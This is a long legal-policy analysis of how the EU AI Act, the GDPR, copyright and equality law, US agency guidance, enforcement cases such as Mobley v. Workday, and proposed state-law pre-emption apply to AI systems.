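Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. Regulators had already punished this under the GDPR. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American company with a database of billions of scraped photos, €20 million, and in 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. With the new ban, a regulator doesn't have to work through the GDPR's general principles, and the maximum fine rises from 4% of worldwide turnover to 7%. But Clearview said it had no customers in the EU. The GDPR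 may reach further in such cases, because it can apply to a company that monitors people in the EU, whereas the AI Act generally requires a sale, a use or an output there.

Emotion recognition shows why Article 5(8) matters. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, for using AI to analyze the emotions in recorded customer calls. Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban prevents a call center from tracking its employees' emotions this way but does not cover its customers' emotions. A bank that analyzed only its customers' emotions this way would comply with Article 5 but could still break the GDPR.

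Other bans remove exceptions in earlier law. The GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveals someone's race, religion or sexual orientation, but allows it with explicit consent, among other exceptions. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act forbids companies from using biometric data to infer these characteristics about individuals, even with their consent. This ban adds to the law because it prohibits some conduct that was previously legal.

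Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, partly overlaps with the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which already forbids traders from distorting consumers' economic decisions. The article also protects people who are not acting as consumers, such as workers, but it applies only if the manipulation causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Someone tricked into an unwanted subscription for €5 a month would probably do better under the directive, because the harm is small.

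The Omnibus added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Making or sharing such material is often a crime already, and in the recitals the European Union acknowledges the overlap and reminds states not to punish anyone twice for the same conduct. The main addition is that a company may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images unless it has reasonable safeguards. The ban on use covers only deployers, which the Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Criminal law therefore still governs cases such as a teenager making a fake nude picture of a classmate.

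The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* argues that the relationship between the bans and the GDPR needs more legal certainty. The savings clauses establish that both apply, but not which authority should act first or how far one should follow the other's findings.

### Duties and permissions built on data protection law

Article 26(9) of the AI Act adds a small duty to an existing one. The GDPR already requires an organization to assess the impact of risky data processing before starting it, but an employer that buys a hiring tool may know too little about the tool to do this well. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to explain the system's capabilities, limits and risks, and Article 26(9) requires the deployer, in this case the employer, to use that information in its assessment. The GDPR would require the assessment even without Article 26(9), but the AI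 Act makes it easier to carry out and leaves less room for carelessness.

Article 10(5) changed earlier law by letting providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The GDPR normally forbids processing such data, but it allows EU law to create exceptions for reasons of substantial public interest. Article 10(5) created one of these exceptions without amending the GDPR's text.

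The Omnibus replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. Deployers and providers of other AI systems and models can now also use sensitive data to correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. They may not pass the sensitive data to another party, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias.

In the hiring example, the vendor doesn't need Article 4a to compare the selection rates of women and men, because sex is not a special category under the GDPR. It would need a legal basis such as Article 4a to make the same comparison by ethnic origin or disability. Article 4a took effect in July 2026, but the Article 10 duty to examine training data for bias starts in December 2027. Until then, vendors may look for this kind of bias, but the AI Act does not require them to.

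### Duties that no older law contained

From December 2027, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a new Annex III system, to show that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The method comes from product safety law, but the Act applies it to uses that product safety law had hardly covered, such as hiring. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself under Article 43(2), so it is less independent than its name suggests.

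The provider must also register the system in an EU database under Article 49. The invented hiring statute has a similar registration clause, but under the Act the provider has to register, and the employer must do so only if it is a public authority. A provider must register an Annex III system even if it decides the system is not high-risk. The Omnibus kept this requirement and only shortened the form.

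Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The city that used AI to decide on housing benefit would have to make this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

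Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk Annex III system and they consider the decision significantly harmful to them. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the GDPR gives a similar right. An Austrian customer had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check, and the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Because the GDPR right concerns automated decisions, Article 86 adds most where a human decides with help from AI.

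It is unclear when Article 86 takes practical effect. Formally, it has applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 lies outside them. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so until December 2027 there are arguably no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. The same problem affects Articles 43 and 49, which are in Section 5.

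### A policy to obey copyright law

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Companies that train models copy enormous numbers of texts and images, which in the EU generally requires the rightholder's permission or a legal exception. The 2019 Copyright Directive has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for this purpose, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right. A reservation for online material, for instance, has to be machine-readable.

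Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must provide for identifying and respecting copyright holders' reservations of rights against text and data mining, including by using state-of-the-art technology. If lawmakers deleted this provision, a newspaper that had reserved its rights could still sue a developer for copying its articles, but nobody could fine a developer merely for having no policy. A developer that trained only on licensed books and never infringed copyright would still break the Act if it had no policy. The duty also covers open-source models, which the Act exempts from some documentation duties.

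The new duty has a different enforcer from copyright law, which normally depends on rightholders who discover the copying and can afford to sue. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the policy and has been able to seek fines since August 2026. Under the recital reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 108*, the AI Office checks whether providers have met their obligations but does not assess training data work by work. A company with a plausible policy could therefore satisfy the AI Office even if it had copied thousands of reserved articles by mistake, and the newspapers would still have to sue.

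Article 53(1)(d) may help authors, because it makes providers publish a summary of their training content. SAA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a group of European authors' societies, calls such duties a welcome first step toward enforcing authors' rights but says that they leave authorization unresolved.

#### Training abroad

Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law governs copying within that country. A developer that copies German novels onto servers in California generally has to follow American law, which may allow the copying as fair use. Location can decide a case, as when Getty Images dropped part of its London lawsuit against Stability AI in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the company had trained its image model in the UK.

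Under Recital 106, any provider that puts a model on the EU market should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training took place. The stated reason is a level playing field, since a company that trained under laxer rules could otherwise undercut one that respected rights reserved under EU law.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) argues that the recital conflicts with the territorial nature of copyright and goes beyond the article it is supposed to explain, which does not mention training abroad. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes this mismatch too and points out that recitals have less legal force than articles. The Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot justify departing from an act's provisions.

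The disagreement is over what "comply" means. If EU copyright law does not govern copying in California, a developer that copies there already complies with it, and its policy could be very short. On this reading, the recital adds a duty, which a recital cannot do. But Article 53(1)(c) also refers to complying with a "reservation of rights", and a company can respect a newspaper's reservation wherever its servers are. The recital would then only clarify the article, and the EU would be setting a condition for selling models in Europe, as it does for imported toys, without applying its copyright law to California.

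The condition would still add a lot to foreign developers' obligations, because it would make them respect reservations that their own copyright law may let them ignore. The objectors are right that lawmakers should have put something this important in the article itself.

Court rulings could make it less important where a model was trained. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorized German song lyrics and could reproduce them. If higher courts agree that a model can itself contain copies, rightholders could sue over models available in Europe wherever those models were trained.

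#### The copyright chapter of the code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Its copyright chapter contains five commitments.

1. *Write, update and implement a copyright policy.* This mostly repeats the Act, though signatories must also make someone in the company responsible.
2. *Crawl only lawfully accessible content.* Signatories promise not to get around paywalls and similar protections, which EU law already restricted. They also exclude websites that European courts or authorities have found to be persistent commercial infringers, which is more specific.
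3. *Follow machine-readable reservations.* The code names robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what to leave alone. This specifies the general wording of the 2019 directive. It may not cover every valid reservation, since a Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that one in plain English might count because AI can read it.
4. *Reduce the risk of infringing outputs.* Article 53(1)(c) does not mention outputs, so this goes beyond its wording.
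5. *Name a contact and accept complaints.* A newspaper gets someone to write to, which neither the Act nor copyright law had guaranteed.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both must show in another way that they meet the copyright duty. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity across the EU, so the last two commitments are less likely to become law for everyone. Signatories' promise to follow robots.txt has no territorial limit, so it largely avoids the dispute about recital 106.

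### The hiring tool in December 2026

Suppose the vendor and the employer from the earlier example are private companies in the EU. The tool passed 12 of 40 women and 30 of 60 men, and rejected the other 28 women and 30 men.

| Rule | Vendor | Employer | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality directives, through national law | Usually not | Yes | Applies |
| GDPR, Art. 22: automated decisions | Sometimes | Yes | Applies |
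| GDPR, Art. 35: impact assessment | Not usually | Yes, if the risk is high | Applies |
| AI Act, Art. 4: support for staff's AI literacy | Yes | Yes | Applies |
| AI Act, Art. 5(1)(f): no emotion recognition | Yes | Yes | Applies |
| AI Act, Art. 50(1): disclosure if a chatbot interviews applicants | Yes | No | Applies |
| AI Act, Arts. 9–15: risk management, data, logs and so on | Yes | No | From December 2027 |
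| AI Act, Art. 26: human oversight, notice to applicants | No | Yes | From December 2027 |

Under the directive on sex equality at work, a neutral practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless the employer can justify it objectively. Intent does not matter. If a rejected woman shows facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The gap between 30% and 50% might be enough to raise that presumption, though EU law has no four-fifths rule and the numbers are small.

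She may never learn those percentages. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, an engineer who had been rejected twice by a German company and wanted to know whom it had hired instead. The court held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination. The old law can therefore deal with the hiring tool once somebody has grounds to suspect discrimination, but it does little to help applicants find those grounds.

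An applicant can also rely on the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It allows them in a few cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, and the applicant can then usually demand that a human review the decision.

Employers often reply that a recruiter makes the final choice. The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 makes that harder to argue. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans, and argued that only the bank made a decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have had to explain the score, even though the bank could not explain it. The judgment clarified a rule that had applied since 2018.

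If the recruiter reads only the 42 applications that the tool passed, the other 58 applicants were rejected automatically. The vendor may also have duties under Article 22, depending on its role. SCHUFA produced scores for its own business, but if a vendor only runs software on the employer's instructions, the decision is probably still the employer's.

The AI Act adds little to earlier law for now. The Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to support the development of that knowledge. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition covers job applicants, so a hiring tool may not rate their nervousness from a video interview.

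From December 2027 the Act will fill some of the gaps, at least for new or redesigned tools. The vendor will have to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The employer will have to tell applicants about the tool and keep its logs for at least six months, subject to data protection law. Until then, an employer may delete the relevant records quickly, partly because the GDPR discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary.

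### Two directives on liability

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022. It would have kept national rules on fault and made it easier to prove a claim. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim had shown fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. The Commission said this would make it easier to bring claims over discrimination in AI recruitment, for example. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

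The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It updates a 1985 law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. Lawyers had long disputed whether software was a product, and the new directive clarifies the old law by stating that it is, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It adds to the old law by extending liability to medically recognized psychological harm and the loss of personal files. It can also make a manufacturer liable for defects that come from its updates.

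If a chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide, the family will have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the death, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect, for example when the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's high-risk requirements could serve as such rules, so postponing them also delays one way for some injured people to prove their case.

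The new directive does not help the rejected applicant, because it does not cover discrimination. It also excludes purely financial losses, so a customer defrauded by an AI agent cannot use it either. The withdrawn directive could have helped both if national law recognized their claims. The applicant can still rely on equality law, which already shifts the burden of proof. The customer has to rely on national fraud and negligence law, with the same uncertainty about who committed the wrong.

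### Does the overlap waste effort or close gaps?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the problem instead of fixing it. Parts of the Omnibus support her complaint. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product safety law already protects people equally well, and the Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the machinery regulation to avoid possible overlaps between the two.

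A city that uses AI to assess housing benefit may have to write both a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, covering the same system, the same tenants and many of the same risks. The amended Article 27 lets the city copy relevant parts of the first assessment into the second, or refer to them. But different authorities supervise the two assessments, and they may disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate.

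Overlapping bans burden companies much less than overlapping paperwork. A company that does not scrape facial images complies with both the GDPR and Article 5 of the AI Act, without having to report separately under each. The case against overlap is therefore strongest for assessments and documentation, which is where the Omnibus mostly tried to reduce it.

The argument for the Act is that it fills gaps in the older laws. Equality law mainly binds the employer, even though the vendor may have caused the problem. Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions in which a human is meaningfully involved. Both laws rely heavily on people noticing that something went wrong, but a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. A vendor that tests its system before the first sale can find a bias that would affect thousands of applicants.

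The new duties can also make the old ones easier to enforce. Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation that the AI Act requires. Under the Omnibus, they must request it from the market surveillance authority, which may slow them down, but they keep any powers they already had to approach companies directly. An equality body investigating the rejection of the 28 women could therefore read the vendor's bias tests. The vendor may have no such tests if it first sold the tool before December 2027 and never redesigned it.

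## What happens when regulators say that old law covers AI?

EU lawmakers added AI duties on top of existing law, while US federal agencies mostly announced that they would enforce the laws they already had. Unlike the UN and the OECD, these agencies can investigate and sue the companies they address. Companies therefore have a practical reason to read an agency's statement even when it only restates old rules.

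### The joint statement of April 2023

In April 2023, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues declared in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems just as they do to other practices. The signatories led the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

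According to its closing note, the statement creates no new rights or obligations and is not enforceable, so it is a restatement under the strike-out test. The most useful part for a company was probably the list of things the agencies had already done. The Justice Department had told a court that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithms that screen tenants, and the FTC had made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected, a penalty that a company aware of the risk of fines might not have known about.

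The agencies also pledged to use their powers "vigorously". That was a promise about enforcement, and their successors were free to drop it.

### How a duty to give reasons reached complex models

In a circular on credit denials, the CFPB had already gone further than the joint statement, and it published a second circular in September 2023. Both concern a lender that rejects an applicant because of a model the lender may not understand. The CFPB's reasoning has five steps.

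1. *The statute.* The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons.
2. *The regulation.* Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must state the principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.
3. *The official interpretations.* The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection to creditworthiness is unclear. The example is the age of the applicant's car.
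4. *The 2022 circular.* The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that these requirements apply whatever technology the lender uses. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons.
5. *The 2023 circular.* Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender may not simply tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a model rejects someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not do.

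The 2022 circular clarified the law by ruling out the defense that a model is too complicated to explain. This follows fairly directly from the regulation, but the consequence is large, because a rule about letters to customers also limits which models a lender can use. The 2023 circular specified how much detail these letters need. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop.

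Accurate reasons for a rejection can be hard to find. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and a typical applicant gets 620. The lender's model deducts 40 points only from people who both work freelance and have moved recently, so an otherwise typical freelancer who has just moved scores 580 and is rejected. If the lender looks for the reason by changing one fact in her application at a time, either change restores the 40 points, so each fact seems to account for the whole loss. If it starts with the typical applicant and adds one fact at a time, neither fact alone lowers the score, so neither seems to matter. Both methods miss the true reason, which is the combination. The 2022 circular says in a footnote that explanation methods of this kind only approximate a model, and it calls for lenders to validate the approximation, but it doesn't recommend a method.

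Even after the circulars, a lender has to disclose which factor counted against an applicant, but not how or why it did.

In both circulars, the CFPB told its own staff how to read the law and advised other enforcers, including state attorneys general, to read it the same way. It described the circulars as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on outsiders, so they did not bind lenders.

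### What the withdrawals of 2025 changed

In January 2025, after the change of administration, the EEOC took its AI documents off its website, including the one on Title VII. On 12 May the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) lists both credit circulars and a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for hiring, but not the joint statement.

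The CFPB gave three reasons for withdrawing the guidance. It now wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It planned to enforce less, so it needed less guidance. And nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were not binding. It did not argue that the circulars on AI had misread the law, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

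Lenders' legal duties therefore stayed the same. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which advises consumers' lawyers, told them how to keep using the withdrawn documents. It points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations all remain, and that a court can still adopt a circular's reasoning if it finds it persuasive (NCLC, 2025). The Supreme Court did something similar in 2017, when it cited an FTC staff commentary that the FTC had withdrawn in 2011. This argument is strong for the 2022 circular, whose conclusion rests on three layers of existing text, but weaker for details such as how precisely to describe a shop, where the CFPB used its own judgment.

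Withdrawing the guidance did lower lenders' chance of getting caught. The bureau announced that it would not prioritize action against companies that departed from the old guidance. Rejected applicants can still sue under ECOA, but they may not know that the reasons in their letter are wrong. Lenders also lost a short official answer to a common question. A large bank's lawyers can work out the answer from Regulation B, but a small lender may not try.

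In 2026 the CFPB changed the regulation itself. Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", which could make lenders liable for disparate impact even if unintentional. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as written. Since 21 July 2026 the regulation has stated that ECOA does not recognize disparate impact liability. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* links the change to an April 2025 executive order against disparate impact rules across the government.

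Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the new rule still forbids intentional discrimination, including the use of neutral criteria as proxies for a protected trait. But a model can learn to use a proxy that nobody chose, and the effects test was the easiest way to deal with such cases. Congress has not amended the statute, so courts could still disagree with the bureau. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* quotes a former CFPB official who hopes they will.

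A statement that "existing law applies" to AI usually refers to whatever the law is at the time, so applicants' protection changes when the law does. Lenders still have to explain denials, as they did when the 2022 circular came out, but the federal rule on discrimination that applies to their models is now weaker.

### Enforcement by the FTC and Massachusetts

The FTC's case against DoNotPay needed almost no new interpretation of existing law. The company sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. Advertising any product's abilities without evidence was already deceptive. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC announced the case in September 2024 under a Democratic chair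 and finalized the order in February 2025 under a Republican one.

On the same day, the FTC announced a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The FTC alleged that users could fill websites with fake ones. Two Republican commissioners dissented because the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted fake reviews written with the tool. In December 2025, after the change, the commission set the order aside, saying that the complaint did not establish a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Both cases applied the same 1914 statute, but the case that lasted restated a rule that both parties accepted, while the Rytr case clarified a disputed point about whether supplying a tool for deception is itself unfair.

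States have stepped in where federal agencies have withdrawn. In April 2024, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell issued an advisory on how the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI. For example, a company may not misrepresent how reliable its AI system is. Campbell also reminded lenders that they must give accurate reasons for denying a loan even when they use AI.

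In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for discriminatory effects. One model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. An automatic rule also rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and some denial letters allegedly gave inaccurate reasons.

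The settlement requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its models, test them for unfair results, and report to the attorney general. The advisory had only restated and clarified existing law, but the settlement turned that law into specific steps for one company. Other lenders have good reason to copy the steps but no duty to. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the old law required them. A state bringing a similar case today could no longer rely on the effects test in Regulation B. It would have to use its own law or persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA.

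### Mobley v. Workday

Courts can extend old law further than an agency's guidance can. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that companies using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Federal discrimination statutes mainly bind employers, and Workday was not the employer, so the case raised the question of whether those statutes covered it. The second clause in the invented hiring statute settles this question from the employer's side.

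Mobley's lawyers relied on the statutes' definition of an employer, which includes an employer's "agent". Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates for employers, but allowed the claim that it was an agent. Employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A spreadsheet isn't an agent, on her reasoning, because nobody delegates that task to it. She noted that Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

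The judge also considered a hypothetical vendor that deliberately built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and didn't tell the employers who used it. The employers would have no discriminatory intent, so if the law did not apply to the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The ruling clarified the word "agent" without new legislation. The EEOC had supported Mobley's argument in a brief. The agency removed its AI guidance the next year, but that did not undo the ruling. However, a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and at that stage of the case the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

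In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley only had to meet a low bar at this stage, by sufficiently alleging a unified policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. The case then came to depend on an older question, whether job applicants can sue under the age discrimination statute over the unintended effects of a hiring practice. Two federal appeals courts have held that applicants, unlike employees, cannot. The question would matter just as much if employers used paper tests. In April 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether a higher court should review it immediately, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026).

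In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

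On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age case, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the age claim, the 15,000 would have to sue one by one, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). Few people would do that, because they might not have got the job anyway.

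### What the cases could not reach

More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates, partly for lack of evidence. According to Workday's filings, the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyze age. Workday also says the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, applicants cannot tell from the result whether AI screened them. Requirements to tell applicants and to keep records that would allow a comparison would be new duties, similar to those the EU will impose on hiring tools from December 2027.

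Discrimination law also doesn't protect people whom a bad tool rejects for no good reason, as long as the tool treats protected groups alike. For example, a model that discarded a tenth of applications at random would probably be legal, even though it would be unfair and useless.

New York City tried to fill part of the gap with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties run to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills. But the law depends heavily on enforcement too. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported at least 17 potential violations at 32 companies where the city had found only one. A tool can also pass an audit of its overall results while systematically screening out Black applicants, according to Stanford research cited by Sellers.

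According to Mills, a Connecticut statute has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. No established defense of that kind existed, so the clause mostly restates or clarifies the law. But unlike the CFPB's circulars, it is binding, and an agency head cannot withdraw it with a notice.

### Existing law as policy in Britain and India

Some governments have chosen to govern AI mainly through existing law. Britain's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles similar to the OECD's and asked existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already had. The government planned to add a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, but lost office in July 2024 without introducing it. The new Labour government promised that month to legislate on the most powerful models,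 but introduced no such bill in 2024 or 2025.

The approach produced some results. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and that others guessed gender and ethnicity from names. The audits were closer to preventive inspection than anything in the Workday case, and they needed no AI statute. But they were voluntary, and the regulator's powers cover personal data, not hiring in general.

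The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also changed existing law. It loosened the restriction on fully automated decisions that Britain had inherited from the GDPR, but kept safeguards such as the right to human review. The government also found gaps in the law that required new criminal offenses. Making child sexual abuse images with AI was already illegal, but possessing software designed to make them was not, so the government proposed criminalizing that in a bill of February 2025.

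India's *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 similarly saw no immediate need for a separate AI law, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks. The guidelines also recommended reviewing those laws for gaps, such as how liability should be divided between developers and deployers.

Relying on existing law was awkward for data protection because most duties in India's 2023 statute had not yet taken effect. Rules published days after the guidelines gave companies 18 months, until May 2027, to prepare.

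India also added a new duty within months. In February 2026 the government used its powers under the Information Technology Act of 2000 to amend its rules for online platforms. The amended rules require labels on realistic AI-generated content and cut the time for removing illegal material after an official order from 36 hours to three. "Existing law" can therefore include an old power to create new duties, and a government with broad powers to do so gives up much less by declining to pass an AI act than a government without them.

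### How a federal moratorium would have sorted state laws

In the United States, whether a state can enforce a law against AI could depend on whether the law was written for AI or is an older law applied to it. Congress can override state law, a power called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

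The bill contained exceptions, including for laws that help AI deployment and for provisions that carry criminal penalties. The most important exception for this subject would have let a state impose a requirement on AI under a "generally applicable law" if it imposed the requirement in the same way on other systems with comparable functions. A court would have had to decide whether the law was general, and then whether it treated AI like its non-AI equivalents.

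| Law | Whom it covers | Likely result under the House bill |
|---|---|---|
| State ban on deceptive business practices | All businesses | Survives |
| New York City's bias audits | Employers using automated hiring tools | Blocked |
| California's safety plans | Developers of the most advanced models | Blocked |
| Connecticut's bar on AI as a defense | Employers accused of discrimination | Disputed |
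| Invented duty to compare selection rates for every hiring test | All employers | Survives |

Connecticut's clause came later, but it is a useful test case. Because it names AI, a company could argue that the state had singled AI out. The state could answer that an employer using an AI tool has the same duties to applicants as one using a paper test. The state's argument seems stronger the more the clause only restates existing law, but losing such a clause would matter little because the underlying discrimination law would survive. The exemption therefore most reliably protected the provisions that added least to existing law.

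In its settlement with Earnest, Massachusetts enforced laws that cover all lenders, but it also wanted the company to inventory and test its models. If the state never demanded similar tests of loan officers who use a printed checklist, Earnest could have argued that the state was not applying the law to both in the same way. An attorney general could safely announce that consumer law covers AI, but specifying what that law required of AI companies would have been riskier. Comparisons with older practices also fail when there is no close equivalent. For example, it isn't clear which older product a court should compare with a chatbot that acts as a teenager's companion.

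The Supreme Court has faced a similar question about airlines. A 1978 statute bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Court held that this blocked states from using general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. It saw no reason to exempt a general law that had the same effect as one written for airlines. A moratorium without an explicit exemption for general laws might have blocked them in the same way.

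Courts can also strike down a law that is worded generally. Federal law protects arbitration agreements but lets states apply ordinary contract rules to them. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky rule that an agent needs explicit authority to sign away someone's right to a court and jury. The Court found that the rule was tailored to arbitration's main feature, giving up that right, even though it did not apply only to arbitration by name. By the same reasoning, a court might reject a law covering all software that writes fluent answers to any question, even if the law never mentioned AI.

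In late June 2025, the Senate considered a compromise with a narrower exemption. The five-year moratorium would have spared general laws, including those on deception and online child safety, only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents worried that companies would use this phrase to challenge the laws the exemption listed. The concern was reasonable, because almost any effective child safety law burdens the companies whose products endanger children. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole moratorium.

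### Where pre-emption stands at the end of 2026

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

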